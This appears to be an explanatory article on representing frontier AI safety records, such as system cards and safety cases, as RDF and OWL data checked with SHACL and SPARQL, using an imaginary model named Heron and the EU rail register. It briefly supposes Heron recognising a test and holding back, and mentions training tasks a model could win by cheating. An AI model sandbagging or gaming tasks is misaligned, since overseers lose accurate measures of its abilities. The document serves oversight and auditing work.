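# Machine-readable ontologies for frontier AI safety documentation: what RDF and OWL can make checkable

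## Frontier safety documents and the idea of a machine-readable record

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build them describe the models' safety mostly in prose, in documents that sometimes run to hundreds of pages. A reviewer who wants to know which test supports which safety claim, or whether the company tested the same model it sells, has to trace the connections by hand.

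An ontology is another way to keep the same record. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. For AI safety, these things include models, tests, safeguards and claims. Two web standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) let software work with such vocabularies. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, is a way to write data as short statements that link into a graph. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a language for writing the vocabulary itself, with enough logic that a program can draw conclusions from the statements. How much the two would help a reviewer depends on what the documents contain, who relies on them, and what "checking" means.

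### What developers publish, and who reads it

The best-known document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's capabilities, the dangers tested for, the test results and the product's safeguards. In a risk report, which is broader, the developer makes a case for how much danger its models pose at a given date and why it considers that level acceptable. Both documents usually refer to a frontier safety policy, the company's standing protocol for keeping risk at an acceptable level. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and one edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve of them.

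The readers with the most direct power over a model are the developer's own staff. Under a Safety and Security Framework from November 2025, hosted by METR, staff compare the results of a risk assessment with a set of risk tiers, weigh the safeguards against the measured risk and add a margin for uncertainty. They go ahead with development, release or use only if they deem the risk acceptable. Outside the company, a regulator reads to check whether the developer has met its legal duties, and an auditor to check whether the developer's account is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, adds users, insurers, investors and policymakers, who are affected by these systems but have little means of scrutinising them.

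According to Brundage and colleagues, the public information available to outsiders rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation. It also rarely shows whether the conclusions hold beyond the test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A better data format would help with the test conditions, since a record can have a required field for them. It would do little about a company that leaves out its bad results, because a record of only the good ones would look complete.

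Brundage and colleagues also ask for "Living assessments, not stale PDFs". Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, so an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to be recorded with its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. If the audit is a PDF, somebody has to remember which conclusions depended on a monitoring system that engineers have since replaced. With linked data, a program can follow links from the monitoring system to every conclusion that depends on it, provided that somebody recorded those links.

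### What the law asks for

State laws now require some of this documentation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework every year that explains how they identify, mitigate and govern catastrophic risks (Aesop Academy, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state.

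The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a company-wide framework and a Safety and Security Model Report for each model the chapter covers. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if a new integration raises the risk.

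These rules concern what a developer writes down and when it revises the text. OpenAI (2026) published a single Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to address both the Californian and European rules. The framework is a prose document, which suggests that neither set of rules requires machine-readable data.

California's law uses the term "catastrophic" risk and the EU's uses "systemic" risk, and the two terms have separate legal definitions. In that framework, OpenAI explains that it uses "systemic" to mean both. This makes the text easier to read, but a Californian official cannot tell from a sentence containing the word whether the risk falls under Californian law, European law, or both. An ontology would keep the two terms separate, and the developer would tag each risk with one or both.

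### The safety case

Unlike a system card or risk report, a safety case must argue for a particular conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The parts of a safety case have fixed names. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim in question.

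Suppose the developer of an imaginary model named Heron claims that it cannot break into a well-defended company network without an expert's help. The evidence is a test report showing that Heron attempted forty practice break-ins and completed none. The developer argues that the practice networks were easier to attack than real ones, that the testers gave Heron good tools and many attempts, and that a model that fails at the easier task in those conditions would also fail at the harder one.

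A critic might reply that Heron recognised the test and held back. Such an objection is called a defeater, meaning a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the argument linking them. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a layout engineers use to divide a case into these three parts. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard for diagramming much the same content as goals, strategies and supporting evidence.

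The method suits aircraft better than it suits Heron. Lee and colleagues point out that the classical safety case depends on predictability. Engineers build to a specification and can list the ways a part may fail. Once they have validated the system, the case mostly holds until the design changes. AI developers, by contrast, discover what a model can do after training it. They often have no settled right answer to test against, so they argue that the new system is no worse than the old one, which perhaps nobody certified. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice. A record that Heron passed is therefore close to useless without the exact version of Heron, the baseline for comparison and the date.

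The practice is still young at the frontier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, offers early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of this kind. But it called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of capability brings surprises. Jasmine Wang, who co-led the company's safety cases program, had returned to OpenAI only in 2025, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni after the company fired all three of them. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*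 described safety cases as something the company had introduced, together with a review before a model passes from research to staff use and again before release.

The guidelines are more concrete than "north star" suggests. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, goes through them in detail. A case should cover three technical matters:

- alignment training, which includes reviewing the training data and repairing tasks that a model could "win" by cheating;
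- containment, meaning the sealed environments in which the model runs and the infrastructure that hosts them;
- live monitoring, with a deadline for answering high-priority alerts and an automatic pause of the run if nobody answers in time.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors are to have enough access to verify it. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could undermine the case, a plan for pausing all related runs takes effect immediately.

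Nearly all of that consists of links between items. A dissenting report disputes a particular case, a response answers a particular objection, a reviewer approves or vetoes a particular run, and a security hole undermines every case that relied on the affected sandbox. A company with one run a year could track these links in a folder of documents, but one with many simultaneous runs would need a database to find every run that depends on a sandbox with a newly discovered hole. Outsiders have begun to ask questions too. Reviewers have examined a safety case from Google DeepMind, and *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports a dispute over how much OpenAI lets its embedded assessors see.

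### RDF and its companions

An RDF statement has three parts, a subject, a property and a value, and for that reason people call it a triple. Take the sentence "Cyber trial 7 tested Heron". As a triple it looks like this:

```
ex:CyberTrial7   ex:tested   ex:Heron .
```

Each of the three names is short for an Internationalized Resource Identifier (IRI). An IRI looks like a web address, and often is one, but it serves as a name for one thing that everybody can reuse. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) stresses that IRIs are global. If the developer, an auditor and a regulator all use the same IRI for Heron, a program can join their records without having to infer whether "Heron", "Heron (March)" and "the model" are the same. The value of a triple can also be a plain date or number, such as the forty attempts in the trial.

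The developer has to decide what each IRI stands for, because RDF does not settle this. For example, `ex:Heron` could name a family of models or one exact set of trained weights. If the developer does not specify which, the record will be as vague on this point as the prose.

A set of triples forms a graph. Heron can be the value in one triple and the subject of many others, so software can follow links from the model to its trials, from the trials to the claims that cite them, and from those claims to the people who approved them. SPARQL is the standard language for querying such graphs. A reviewer could use it to find every claim about Heron whose only evidence comes from tests on an earlier version.

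A named graph is a group of triples with its own IRI. Named graphs let a database keep the developer's statements separate from the auditor's and record details about each group, such as who published it and when. Information about who produced a statement or file, when, and from what is called provenance. RDF has no standard way to indicate that a graph's name stands for the source of its contents, so the parties have to agree on that convention themselves.

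W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a newer edition of the standard, goes further by letting an author record that somebody claims something without stating it as fact. It reached Candidate Recommendation, a late draft stage, in April. An auditor could enter "the developer claims that Heron cannot break into networks" without taking a position on whether it can.

The ontology defines the terms. It might define `ex:tested` as a relation between a trial and a model, and classify every cyber trial as an evaluation and every evaluation as evidence. If the developer writes this in OWL, a program called a reasoner can infer that cyber trial 7 is evidence, even though nobody entered that fact. The larger benefit is probably agreement on what terms mean. Lee and colleagues complain that safety claims from different organisations are hard to compare, because one team's "robustness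 claim" may be quite different from another's.

Formal definitions can also introduce errors. Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families, including empirical, expert-driven and comparative evidence, and say that overlap between their categories is expected and legitimate. OWL lets an author declare that two classes have no members in common. If an author declared this of these families, a sound comparison based on expert judgement would produce a contradiction.

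Unlike ordinary databases, OWL follows the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement counts as unknown rather than false. If the record contains a claim with no evidence attached, an OWL reasoner does not flag it, because the evidence might exist elsewhere. This is sensible for the web, where no single source is complete, but awkward for a safety record, where reviewers want to find missing evidence.

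W3C describes SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, as a language for validating RDF graphs against a set of conditions. These conditions are called "shapes" and are also written in RDF. A shape for safety cases might require every claim to have at least one piece of evidence, and every test result to carry a date and a model version. SPHN's *SHACL*, a guide from a Swiss health-data network, explains that the software takes in the data and the shapes and produces a validation report. SHACL has been an official W3C recommendation for years, but its next edition, *SHACL 1.2 Core*, is still a working draft.

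### Three meanings of "checkable"

Lee and colleagues imagine a tool, the AI Safety Case Validator, that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to examine the safety cases developers submit. It could check a case for completeness and consistency, compare it with standards such as ISO 42001, verify that the evidence is authentic, and assess whether the safeguards still work. The word "validate" covers all of these very different tasks. "Checkable" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the form of a record, the support that the evidence lends a claim, or the truth of the evidence.

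A check of form tests whether the record is complete and well formed. For example, it can test whether each claim about Heron points to some evidence, and whether the test report has a date and names a version of Heron that exists in the record. Software can run these checks quickly and consistently once somebody has written down what a complete record contains. Deciding what it should contain takes a lot of human judgement. A shape that requires one piece of evidence per claim will pass a claim even if its only evidence is bad.

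A check of support assesses whether the evidence, if true, gives good reason to believe the claim. Suppose that Heron did fail at all forty practice break-ins. Whether it follows that Heron could not break into a real network depends on how hard the practice networks were, how well the testers drew out the model's abilities, and what one makes of the suspicion that it held back. Part of this check can be done with logic. In W3C's terms, one graph entails another if every arrangement of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true. So if the developer writes the step from evidence to claim as a formal rule ("a model that fails trial 7 cannot break into real networks"), a reasoner can derive the claim from the test result without error. The conclusion then depends on the rule, and whether to accept the rule is what the experts were already arguing about. But because the rule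 is now explicit, a critic can attach a defeater to it.

A check of truth establishes whether the trial took place as the report describes, on that version of the model, with those results. RDF cannot guarantee this. Under the standard, a triple that an author asserts is a claim that something is so, and a graph is all of those claims joined by "and". A developer could invent trial 7 entirely and still produce a record that passes every shape and supports every conclusion. Software working on the graph alone can detect only some contradictions. If the record gives Heron's total of completed break-ins as zero in one place and three in another, and the ontology allows only one total per trial, a reasoner can show that the statements cannot all be true. It cannot show which of them is false, or detect a falsehood that is consistent with the rest of the record.

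Lee and colleagues assume in their definition of evidence that the facts it establishes "can be trusted". Somebody has to check this outside the record, by examining the raw transcripts or the test environment, or by repeating the trial on the model itself. This is why Brundage and colleagues put so much weight on access. They grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at level one and judge that levels three and four are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

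## How a record is built and checked by software

Heron's developer also wants to know whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. Its safety team writes 50 laboratory-planning tasks and gives Heron web search and a tool for running Python code. Heron gets 12 tasks right, or 24%. Company policy requires the developer to add safeguards before release if the score is 30% or higher. Because Heron scores below that threshold, the developer claims that it lacks the dangerous skill.

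A system card could report all this in a sentence or two, but a machine-readable record of the same result takes about a dozen RDF statements, plus rules for software to apply to them. Someone has to choose the terms before the statements can be written.

### Choosing the terms

Ontology designers usually start with a list of questions that the finished record must be able to answer. They call these competency questions. For the laboratory test, the list might read:

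- Which exact version of Heron did the testers run?
- Which test suite did they use, and when?
- Which tools could the model use?
- How many tasks did it get right, and out of how many?
- Which safety claim cites the result, and what threshold applies?

Answering each question requires one or more terms. "When" requires a property that holds a date, and "which tools" requires a property that links a test to each tool. In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) built a system for traceable financial analysis this way. They settled on five questions before any modelling, then included only the classes, properties and validation rules that at least one question required.

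This discipline keeps a vocabulary small enough for an outsider to read in full, but an auditor cannot use the record to answer a question that is not on the list. The list above omits how many attempts Heron had at each task, so the record has no field for that number and no validation rule will flag its absence. Nasir and colleagues concede that having a fixed list does not prove the list is complete.

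It therefore matters who writes the questions. A developer's staff would naturally ask what they need for a release decision, such as whether the score is under the threshold. An auditor is more likely to ask how many attempts were made, or whether the staff ran the suite earlier and got a higher score. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025), which presents an ontology for safety arguments, includes separate lists of questions for engineers, domain experts and auditors.

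Some of the questions concern the definitions. Keet and Khan (2024), in *Discerning and Characterising Types of Competency Questions for Ontologies*, distinguish five types and offer a repository of 438 examples. Scoping questions establish what the vocabulary has to cover, and validating questions test whether the finished vocabulary works as intended. The other three types (foundational, relationship and metaproperty questions) concern the nature of the things and relations that the terms name. For Heron, someone has to ask whether "model" means a set of trained weights or the weights together with the software around them. Web search is part of the software, so the answer determines whether Heron with search and Heron without it are one model or two.

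Language models can draft such lists, though perhaps not very well. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (July 2025) compared questions that ontology engineers wrote by hand with questions from fixed sentence patterns and from language models. The engineers' questions suited ontology design best. They were simpler and easier to read, and only they captured requirements that the source text left implicit. The language models' questions were relevant but overlapped little with the engineers' questions or with each other. Newer models may do better.

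Designers can also borrow terms. W3C advises authors to reuse existing identifiers where they can, because a vocabulary becomes more valuable as more people use it. Dublin Core, a widely used set of terms for describing documents, has properties for a title, a creator and a date. But its "date" can mean any date in the life of a thing, and an auditor needs to know whether 14 March is the date of the test or the date the result was published. The developer could define a narrower term to make this clear, but other companies' software would not recognise it.

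### Thirteen statements

Here is the laboratory test in Turtle, a common text format for RDF. The prefix `ex:` marks terms the developer invented, and `xsd:` marks standard data types.

```
ex:LabTrial3  a  ex:Trial ;
    ex:tested       ex:HeronV2 ;
    ex:usedSuite    ex:LabSuite1 ;
    ex:date         "2026-03-14T09:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
    ex:allowedTool  ex:WebSearch , ex:Python ;
    ex:tasksTotal   50 ;
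    ex:tasksSolved  12 ;
    ex:score        0.24 ;
    ex:supports     ex:LabClaim .
```

ex:LabClaim  a  ex:Claim ;
    ex:text       "Heron V2 lacks dangerous laboratory skill." ;
    ex:threshold  0.30 .
```

The word `a` means "is a", so the record begins by stating that laboratory trial 3 is a trial. A semicolon means the next line has the same subject, and a comma means it has the same subject and property. The block contains thirteen triples when written out, ten about the trial and three about the claim.

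The record gives each test run its own identifier and attaches the model, suite, date, tools and score to it. A triple joins only two things, so the single triple "Heron scored 0.24" would leave out the suite, date and tools. If Heron later took the same test without web search and scored 0.16, the graph would hold two scores for Heron and nothing to show which conditions each belonged to. W3C notes that RDF can express relations among more than two things only indirectly, and giving the event its own identifier is the usual way to do this.

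Values have types. The score is a number, so software can compare it with another number. If someone typed "24%" in quotation marks, the score would be text, which looks the same to a human reader but which software can't compare as a number.

The property `ex:supports` records the developer's view that the result supports the claim, but entering the triple does not make that view correct.

### The missing date

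If the date is deleted, an auditor can't tell whether the test came before or after any further training the developer may have given Heron in April. A spreadsheet would show an empty cell where the date had been. An RDF graph is a set of statements, so the remaining twelve still form a valid graph, and nothing marks the missing one. W3C describes RDF graphs as static snapshots. Removing a statement produces a different graph, which doesn't show what the old one contained.

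The obvious remedy is to put a requirement into the ontology. In OWL, the developer could write that every trial has at least one date:

```
ex:Trial  rdfs:subClassOf  [
    a  owl:Restriction ;
    owl:onProperty      ex:date ;
    owl:someValuesFrom  xsd:dateTime ] .
```

The square brackets describe an unnamed class of everything that has at least one date, and the statement places all trials in that class. The record for laboratory trial 3 lacks a date, but a reasoner applying this rule infers that the trial has at least one, because every trial does. The reasoner reports no error, although it cannot supply the date and a query for the date returns nothing.

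OWL treats the rule that every trial has a date as a fact about trials, not as a requirement that the record include the date. When the record omits it, the reasoner applies the open-world assumption and treats the date as existing but unknown.

An OWL reasoner reports an error only if statements contradict each other. For example, if the ontology allows only one date per trial, entering two different dates for the same trial creates a contradiction. A missing date doesn't create one unless someone explicitly states that the trial had no date, so the reasoner won't detect a date left out by accident.

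Software may miss real contradictions in a record. W3C does not require programs to detect inconsistencies, and it lets them show users all, some or none of what follows from a graph. An auditor who hears that a record "passed OWL checking" should ask which program ran and which inferences it draws.

SHACL handles the missing date differently. The developer, or a regulator, writes a shape:

```
ex:TrialShape  a  sh:NodeShape ;
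    sh:targetClass  ex:Trial ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path      ex:date ;
        sh:datatype  xsd:dateTime ;
        sh:minCount  1 ;
        sh:maxCount  1 ] .
```

The validator finds everything in the graph that has the type `ex:Trial`, follows the property `ex:date` from each one, and counts the values. For laboratory trial 3 it counts zero. The minimum is one, so it produces a report with these entries:

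| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Does the graph conform? | No |
| Item at fault (the "focus node") | `ex:LabTrial3` |
| Property involved | `ex:date` |
| Kind of rule broken | Minimum count |
| Severity | Violation |

The report is written in RDF, so the developer can store it beside the record and an auditor can query many reports at once.

The OWL rule and the SHACL rule both mean "at least one date" in English, but they give different results because the SHACL validator counts only what is in the graph. Bonino (2022) lists this as the closed-world assumption in *Shapes Constraint Language*, a set of university lecture slides. The assumption is usually right for a safety record because the developer ran the test and knows the date, so a missing date means somebody left it out.

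### How a shape can miss the fault

A validator can report that a graph conforms without having checked anything in it. The shape above applies only to things the record labels as trials. If the person who deleted the date also deleted the line `a ex:Trial`, the validator would find nothing to check and report that the graph conforms. It would report the same for an empty graph.

If the ontology states in OWL that anything with the property `ex:tested` is a trial, a reasoner can infer that laboratory trial 3 is a trial even though its label is gone. A SHACL validator run on the graph with that inference added then finds the trial and reports the missing date. SHACL validators do not have to draw such inferences themselves, so somebody has to run the reasoner first. Nasir and colleagues avoid depending on a reasoner by writing out the broader class of every item when they build the graph.

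Without the `sh:datatype` line in the shape, the OWL rule could hide a missing date that the SHACL rule is meant to find. Some software writes its inferences back into the graph, and it might record "some date exists" as a placeholder, which RDF calls a blank node. The minimum-count rule would count this placeholder as a value and accept it. The `sh:datatype` line rejects the placeholder because it is not a date.

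Validation can miss a misnamed property. If a member of staff enters `ex:dateOfTest` instead of `ex:date`, the validator reports that the date is missing. But if the property is optional, such as a note about a technical failure during the test, the validator reports nothing, and queries that use the correct name won't find the note. A designer can "close" a shape so that it rejects any property not on its list. This catches the wrong name, but it also rejects an auditor's comment on the trial unless the designer has listed a property for it.

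The shapes can contain mistakes too. W3C does not require a validator to check that the shapes are well formed, and leaves the result undefined if they are not. In the 2017 standard, the overall verdict is false if validation produces any result at all, including one that the designer marked as less serious than a violation. A regulator who receives only the line "conforms: true" learns very little, and also needs the shapes and some evidence that they matched the trials in the record.

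### Two names for one model

OWL also does not assume that two identifiers name two different things. This makes sense on the web, where a developer might call a model `ex:HeronV2` while an auditor independently gives the same weights another name.

In March the testers ran laboratory trial 3 on `ex:HeronV2`, a late training version of Heron. In May a colleague preparing the system card added a statement that the trial also tested `ex:HeronRelease`, the version on sale. The ontology allows each trial to test at most one model. A person would suspect a mistake, but an OWL reasoner takes all the statements as true and infers that `ex:HeronV2` and `ex:HeronRelease` are two names for the same model.

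From then on, everything in the record about one version also applies to the other. Every cyber trial of the March version counts as a trial of the product on sale, although the developer may have trained the model for another month in between. Whether a company tested the same model it sells is one of the main things a reviewer wants to find out, and because of a clerical error, the software now reports that it did.

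The developer can prevent this by stating that the two identifiers name different models. The reasoner then reports a contradiction. But somebody has to remember to add that statement for each pair of versions, or use OWL's shorthand for declaring a list of things distinct.

If a trial record has two identifiers for the tested model, a SHACL rule that allows one tested model per trial reports a violation. This can be a false alarm, because the developer's name and the auditor's name may refer to the same set of weights. Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is SHACL Suitable for Data Quality Assessment?* that SHACL's core language cannot use a statement that two identifiers name the same thing, so the validator counts two models even if the record says they are the same. A false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to resolve, but wrongly treating two models as one could go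 unnoticed for the life of the product. It therefore seems safer to treat two names as two models until somebody has shown otherwise.

### What shapes cover in general

Dates are easy to check with a shape. To find out what else shapes can check, Cortés and colleagues tried to write 69 data quality measures from an earlier survey in SHACL's core language, the part that every SHACL validator must support. According to their tables, the core language covers 22 of the measures fully, 22 partly and 25 not at all.

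Shapes worked well for checking required fields, data types, permitted ranges and agreement with the ontology. They worked poorly for checking semantic accuracy, which is how well values represent the real world. Of five measures of semantic accuracy, shapes covered none fully and two partly, and those two needed an expert to supply outside knowledge, such as a list of permitted values. Coverage of trustworthiness was also below half.

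Security is one of two categories with full marks, but its measures check only whether certain properties, such as a digital signature, are present. A shape can therefore confirm that Heron's record has a signature attached. Other software has to verify that the signature is genuine, because a core SHACL validator works only with what is in the graph.

The core language also lacks arithmetic. It can compare two values attached to the same item, so it can require that `ex:tasksSolved` be no greater than `ex:tasksTotal`, but it cannot divide 12 by 50 and check that the result is 0.24. An extension called SHACL-SPARQL can do this by placing queries inside shapes. Cortés and colleagues studied only the core language, partly because it is easier to read for people who know the subject but not the query language. This matters for AI safety, where a biologist is probably the best person to say what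 a complete biology test looks like.

Speed should rarely be a problem. Their prototype took between 40 seconds and three hours to apply 500 to 740 shapes to three public datasets, the largest of which had about 3.6 million triples. At thirteen triples per trial, a developer's record would need more than a quarter of a million trials to reach that size, though it could reach it sooner if the developer entered every answer from every test separately.

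### The threshold as a query

The developer's main question is whether Heron reached the threshold. In SPARQL, the query might look like this:

```
SELECT ?trial ?score ?threshold
WHERE {
  ?trial  ex:tested     ex:HeronV2 ;
          ex:score      ?score ;
          ex:supports   ?claim .
  ?claim  ex:threshold  ?threshold .
  FILTER ( ?score >= ?threshold )
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. The software finds every set of values for them that matches the graph, which here gives laboratory trial 3, its score of 0.24, the claim it supports and the threshold of 0.30. The `FILTER` line then discards any match whose score is below the threshold. Since 0.24 is less than 0.30, the query returns an empty table.

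The same query also returns an empty table if the score is missing, if somebody misspelt `ex:score`, or if nobody linked the trial to its claim, and the developer would read that table as good news too. The same happens if the score is the text "24%", because the software cannot compare text with a number and drops the match. W3C warns that comparison errors like this silently produce no results in a plain query, whereas a SHACL range rule reports a violation when it cannot make the comparison.

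A range rule is therefore worth adding to the shape. Requiring every score to be a number from 0 to 1 catches both the text "24%" and a score entered as 24. The threshold needs the same rule, because no model could reach a threshold entered as 30 when scores run from 0 to 1.

For missing scores the developer can write a second query. W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013) provides a filter, `NOT EXISTS`, which keeps a match only if some further pattern is absent from the data:

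```
SELECT ?trial
WHERE {
  ?trial  ex:tested  ex:HeronV2 .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?trial  ex:score  ?score }
}
```

This query lists every trial of Heron that has no score. Like SHACL, and unlike an OWL reasoner, it can test whether data is missing. Together, the two queries distinguish three outcomes that an empty table would not: the score reached the threshold, it stayed below, or nobody recorded one.

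Nasir and colleagues built the same three-way distinction into their software and tested it on England's public hospital waiting-time figures for August 2026, checking which healthcare providers met a 92% threshold. Of the 532 providers with usable figures, 91 met it and 441 did not. One further provider was on the official list but had no usable figures, and the software reported it as unavailable instead of entering a zero. A separate check using standard tools gave the same answer for all 533, so the distinction does not depend on special software.

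For the hospitals, a zero would have counted as a failure, and the provider would surely have complained. In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is reassuring, so if a program filled in Heron's missing score with zero, Heron would pass comfortably and nobody at the company would have a reason to object.

The answer also depends on which data the query runs on. A developer might run it on its full internal database and then send an auditor only an extract. Nasir and colleagues test for this by evaluating each condition separately on the whole graph, on the evidence that a finding cites, and on the explanation that the reader receives. When they rechecked 21 of their own earlier financial findings, the explanation was sufficient for 19. For the other two, unusual trading volume had triggered the finding, but the explanation omitted it. The findings were correct by the system's own rule,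 but a reader could not have confirmed them from the explanation. In Heron's case, an extract that contained the score but not the threshold would have the same defect.

Merging data can also hide gaps. Nasir and colleagues cite work on railway data in which merging several contributors' graphs hid the fact that one lacked a reference, because another supplied it. If an auditor's file gives a date for laboratory trial 3, the merged graph passes the date rule even though the developer's own record still lacks a date, so it is better to check the developer's record before merging.

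### A false score

Suppose Heron actually got 19 of the 50 tasks right, or 38%, which is well above the threshold. A staff member enters 12 correct answers and a score of 0.24, by mistake or on purpose, and restores the missing date.

The false record passes every check. The OWL reasoner finds no contradiction, because a model could get 12 tasks right. The SHACL validator finds one date of the right type, a score between 0 and 1, and no more correct answers than tasks. The threshold query and the query for missing scores both return empty tables. A further query divides 12 by 50 and gets 0.24, which matches the recorded score.

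If the staff member had changed the score to 0.24 but left the number of correct answers at 19, the arithmetic check would have caught the mismatch. Many honest mistakes make the data inconsistent in this way.

Nasir and colleagues concede that in their system, too, a wrong number of the right type or an irrelevant source in the right format can satisfy every shape. They therefore distinguish several properties, since a graph can have the right structure and point to some evidence for each answer even when the evidence is incomplete, the calculation is wrong, or the figures do not match the original source. For the hospital data, they tested the match with the source by recalculating the results from the publisher's raw figures and comparing them with its workbook. They have not yet tested whether any of this helps human auditors work better.

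The developer could make a false score harder to enter by recording each of the 50 answers as its own item and using a query to count the correct ones, instead of typing the total by hand. To report 12 correct answers instead of 19, somebody would then have to falsify seven of them. The graph would still contain only what the developer put into it, but an auditor could pick a few answers at random, read what Heron wrote, and check whether each one is right, which is much easier than checking whether 24% is right.

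A score can also mislead when every number is correct. Nasir and colleagues found an example in their financial data. One measure was labelled "cumulative abnormal return", which in finance means a share's return minus the return expected from the market. The software never subtracted the expected return, and for the Indonesian companies the figure was the sum of ordinary daily returns. The graph had passed its SHACL checks because the shapes required a decimal number and the figure was one. The researchers found the problem by reading the code and tracing where the data came from.

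The word "score" in Heron's record could hide something similar. Perhaps Heron got 12 tasks right with one attempt at each, and would have got 19 right with ten attempts at each. Someone trying to misuse the model could keep trying, so the higher figure is arguably the relevant one. The record contains no false statement, and no rule could have caught the omission, because the vocabulary has no term for the number of attempts. The remedy is to add the number of attempts per task to the designers' list of questions, create a property for the answer, and write a shape that requires it.

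## Where regulators use RDF: railways and electricity grids

Two European industries already exchange technical records in RDF, on a far larger scale than Heron's thirteen statements. Railway infrastructure managers describe their tracks to an EU agency, which publishes the descriptions as a graph of about 33.6 million triples. Electricity grid operators exchange models of their networks, and software merges the models to predict how power will flow across borders. Both systems have a basis in EU law. A regulator collecting safety records from several AI developers would face many of the same problems, because each developer would describe only its own systems and might misuse the shared terms.

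### The rail register

A train can use a line only if the two are compatible, for example in electrical supply and signalling equipment. The EU's Register of Infrastructure (RINF) collects such facts about the network. EIM, an association of rail infrastructure managers, lists checking a train against a route as one of RINF's two core uses.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/777* (2019) sets the register's common specifications. Each infrastructure manager, a company or public body that runs tracks, submits data on its own network to the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). A country may appoint a national body to coordinate the submissions, but according to ERA's *National Registration Entity*, this must not put the data's availability at risk.

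The Commission amended the regulation in August 2023 through Regulation 2023/1694. The regulation now mentions ERA's ontology explicitly (Chiem Dao, Atemezing and Debruyne, *Keeping track of errors*, 2026). ERA issues the ontology as a technical document under the EU's rail interoperability directive, and the document covers definitions and requirements for quality and accuracy. The ontology's terms therefore have an official standing that most ontologies lack. ERA's *RINF Application Guide* (2025) explains how to apply the regulation but creates no legal duties of its own.

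The ontology has about 76 classes, 600 properties and more than 80 lists of permitted codes. ERA revises it often. Version 3.3.4 of the *ERA Ontology* (Atemezing, Patru and Duhoux, 2026), published in August 2026, imports existing vocabularies for time, location, organisations and provenance.

### What the rail rules catch

ERA's guide describes two kinds of validation before publication. One uses XML schemas, which check the structure of a file, and the other uses SHACL. Chiem Dao and colleagues studied a set of SHACL rules that contains 458 shapes. One shape allows at most one value for the maximum current a train may draw, and that value must be a whole number from 0 to 9999.

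The rule would accept 8000 where the true figure is 800. It sets no minimum count, so it would also accept a line with no value.

Other shapes check codes against ERA's lists. A manager recording the version of the European Train Control System on a line has to pick a code from the list for that property. The validator uses the ontology to identify the right list, then checks that the code is in it.

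The consultancy Kapernikov warned in *RINF 2026* (2026) that infrastructure managers faced a compliance deadline in March 2026 and that the required data was expanding substantially. Chiem Dao and colleagues tested a copy of the register from mid-February, a few weeks before the deadline. It contained data from 44 operators, and the validator reported 1,217,993 violations. A lot of the data needed work at that point, though a copy made before the deadline cannot show who met it.

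That is roughly one violation for every 28 triples, but this does not mean that one triple in 28 is wrong, because a single mistake can break several rules. Some violations may also come from a difference between versions, since the researchers applied version 3.2.0 of the shapes to data that they combined with version 3.0.1 of the ontology. Only 54 shapes seem to have produced any errors, which suggests that the same few mistakes recur many times, perhaps because of the software that managers use to export their data.

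Data in the register is validated before publication, yet the register contains a million violations. Either ERA publishes data with known faults, or the rules it used at the time were different from the ones in the study. Either way, the presence of a value in the register does not mean that it passes the current rules.

### Rules that need several graphs

The train-control rule needs data from three places. The manager's graph contains the code, ERA's ontology identifies the right list, and a third graph contains the list. Standard SHACL works on one graph at a time, so ERA's scripts merge the graphs before validation.

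Once the graphs are merged, the validator cannot determine who supplied a triple. Managers sometimes accidentally create their own codes under ERA's prefix. These codes then look official, and a rule meant to enforce ERA's list can accept them. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it required an auditor's approval for every safety claim, because a developer could satisfy the rule by stating that the auditor had approved.

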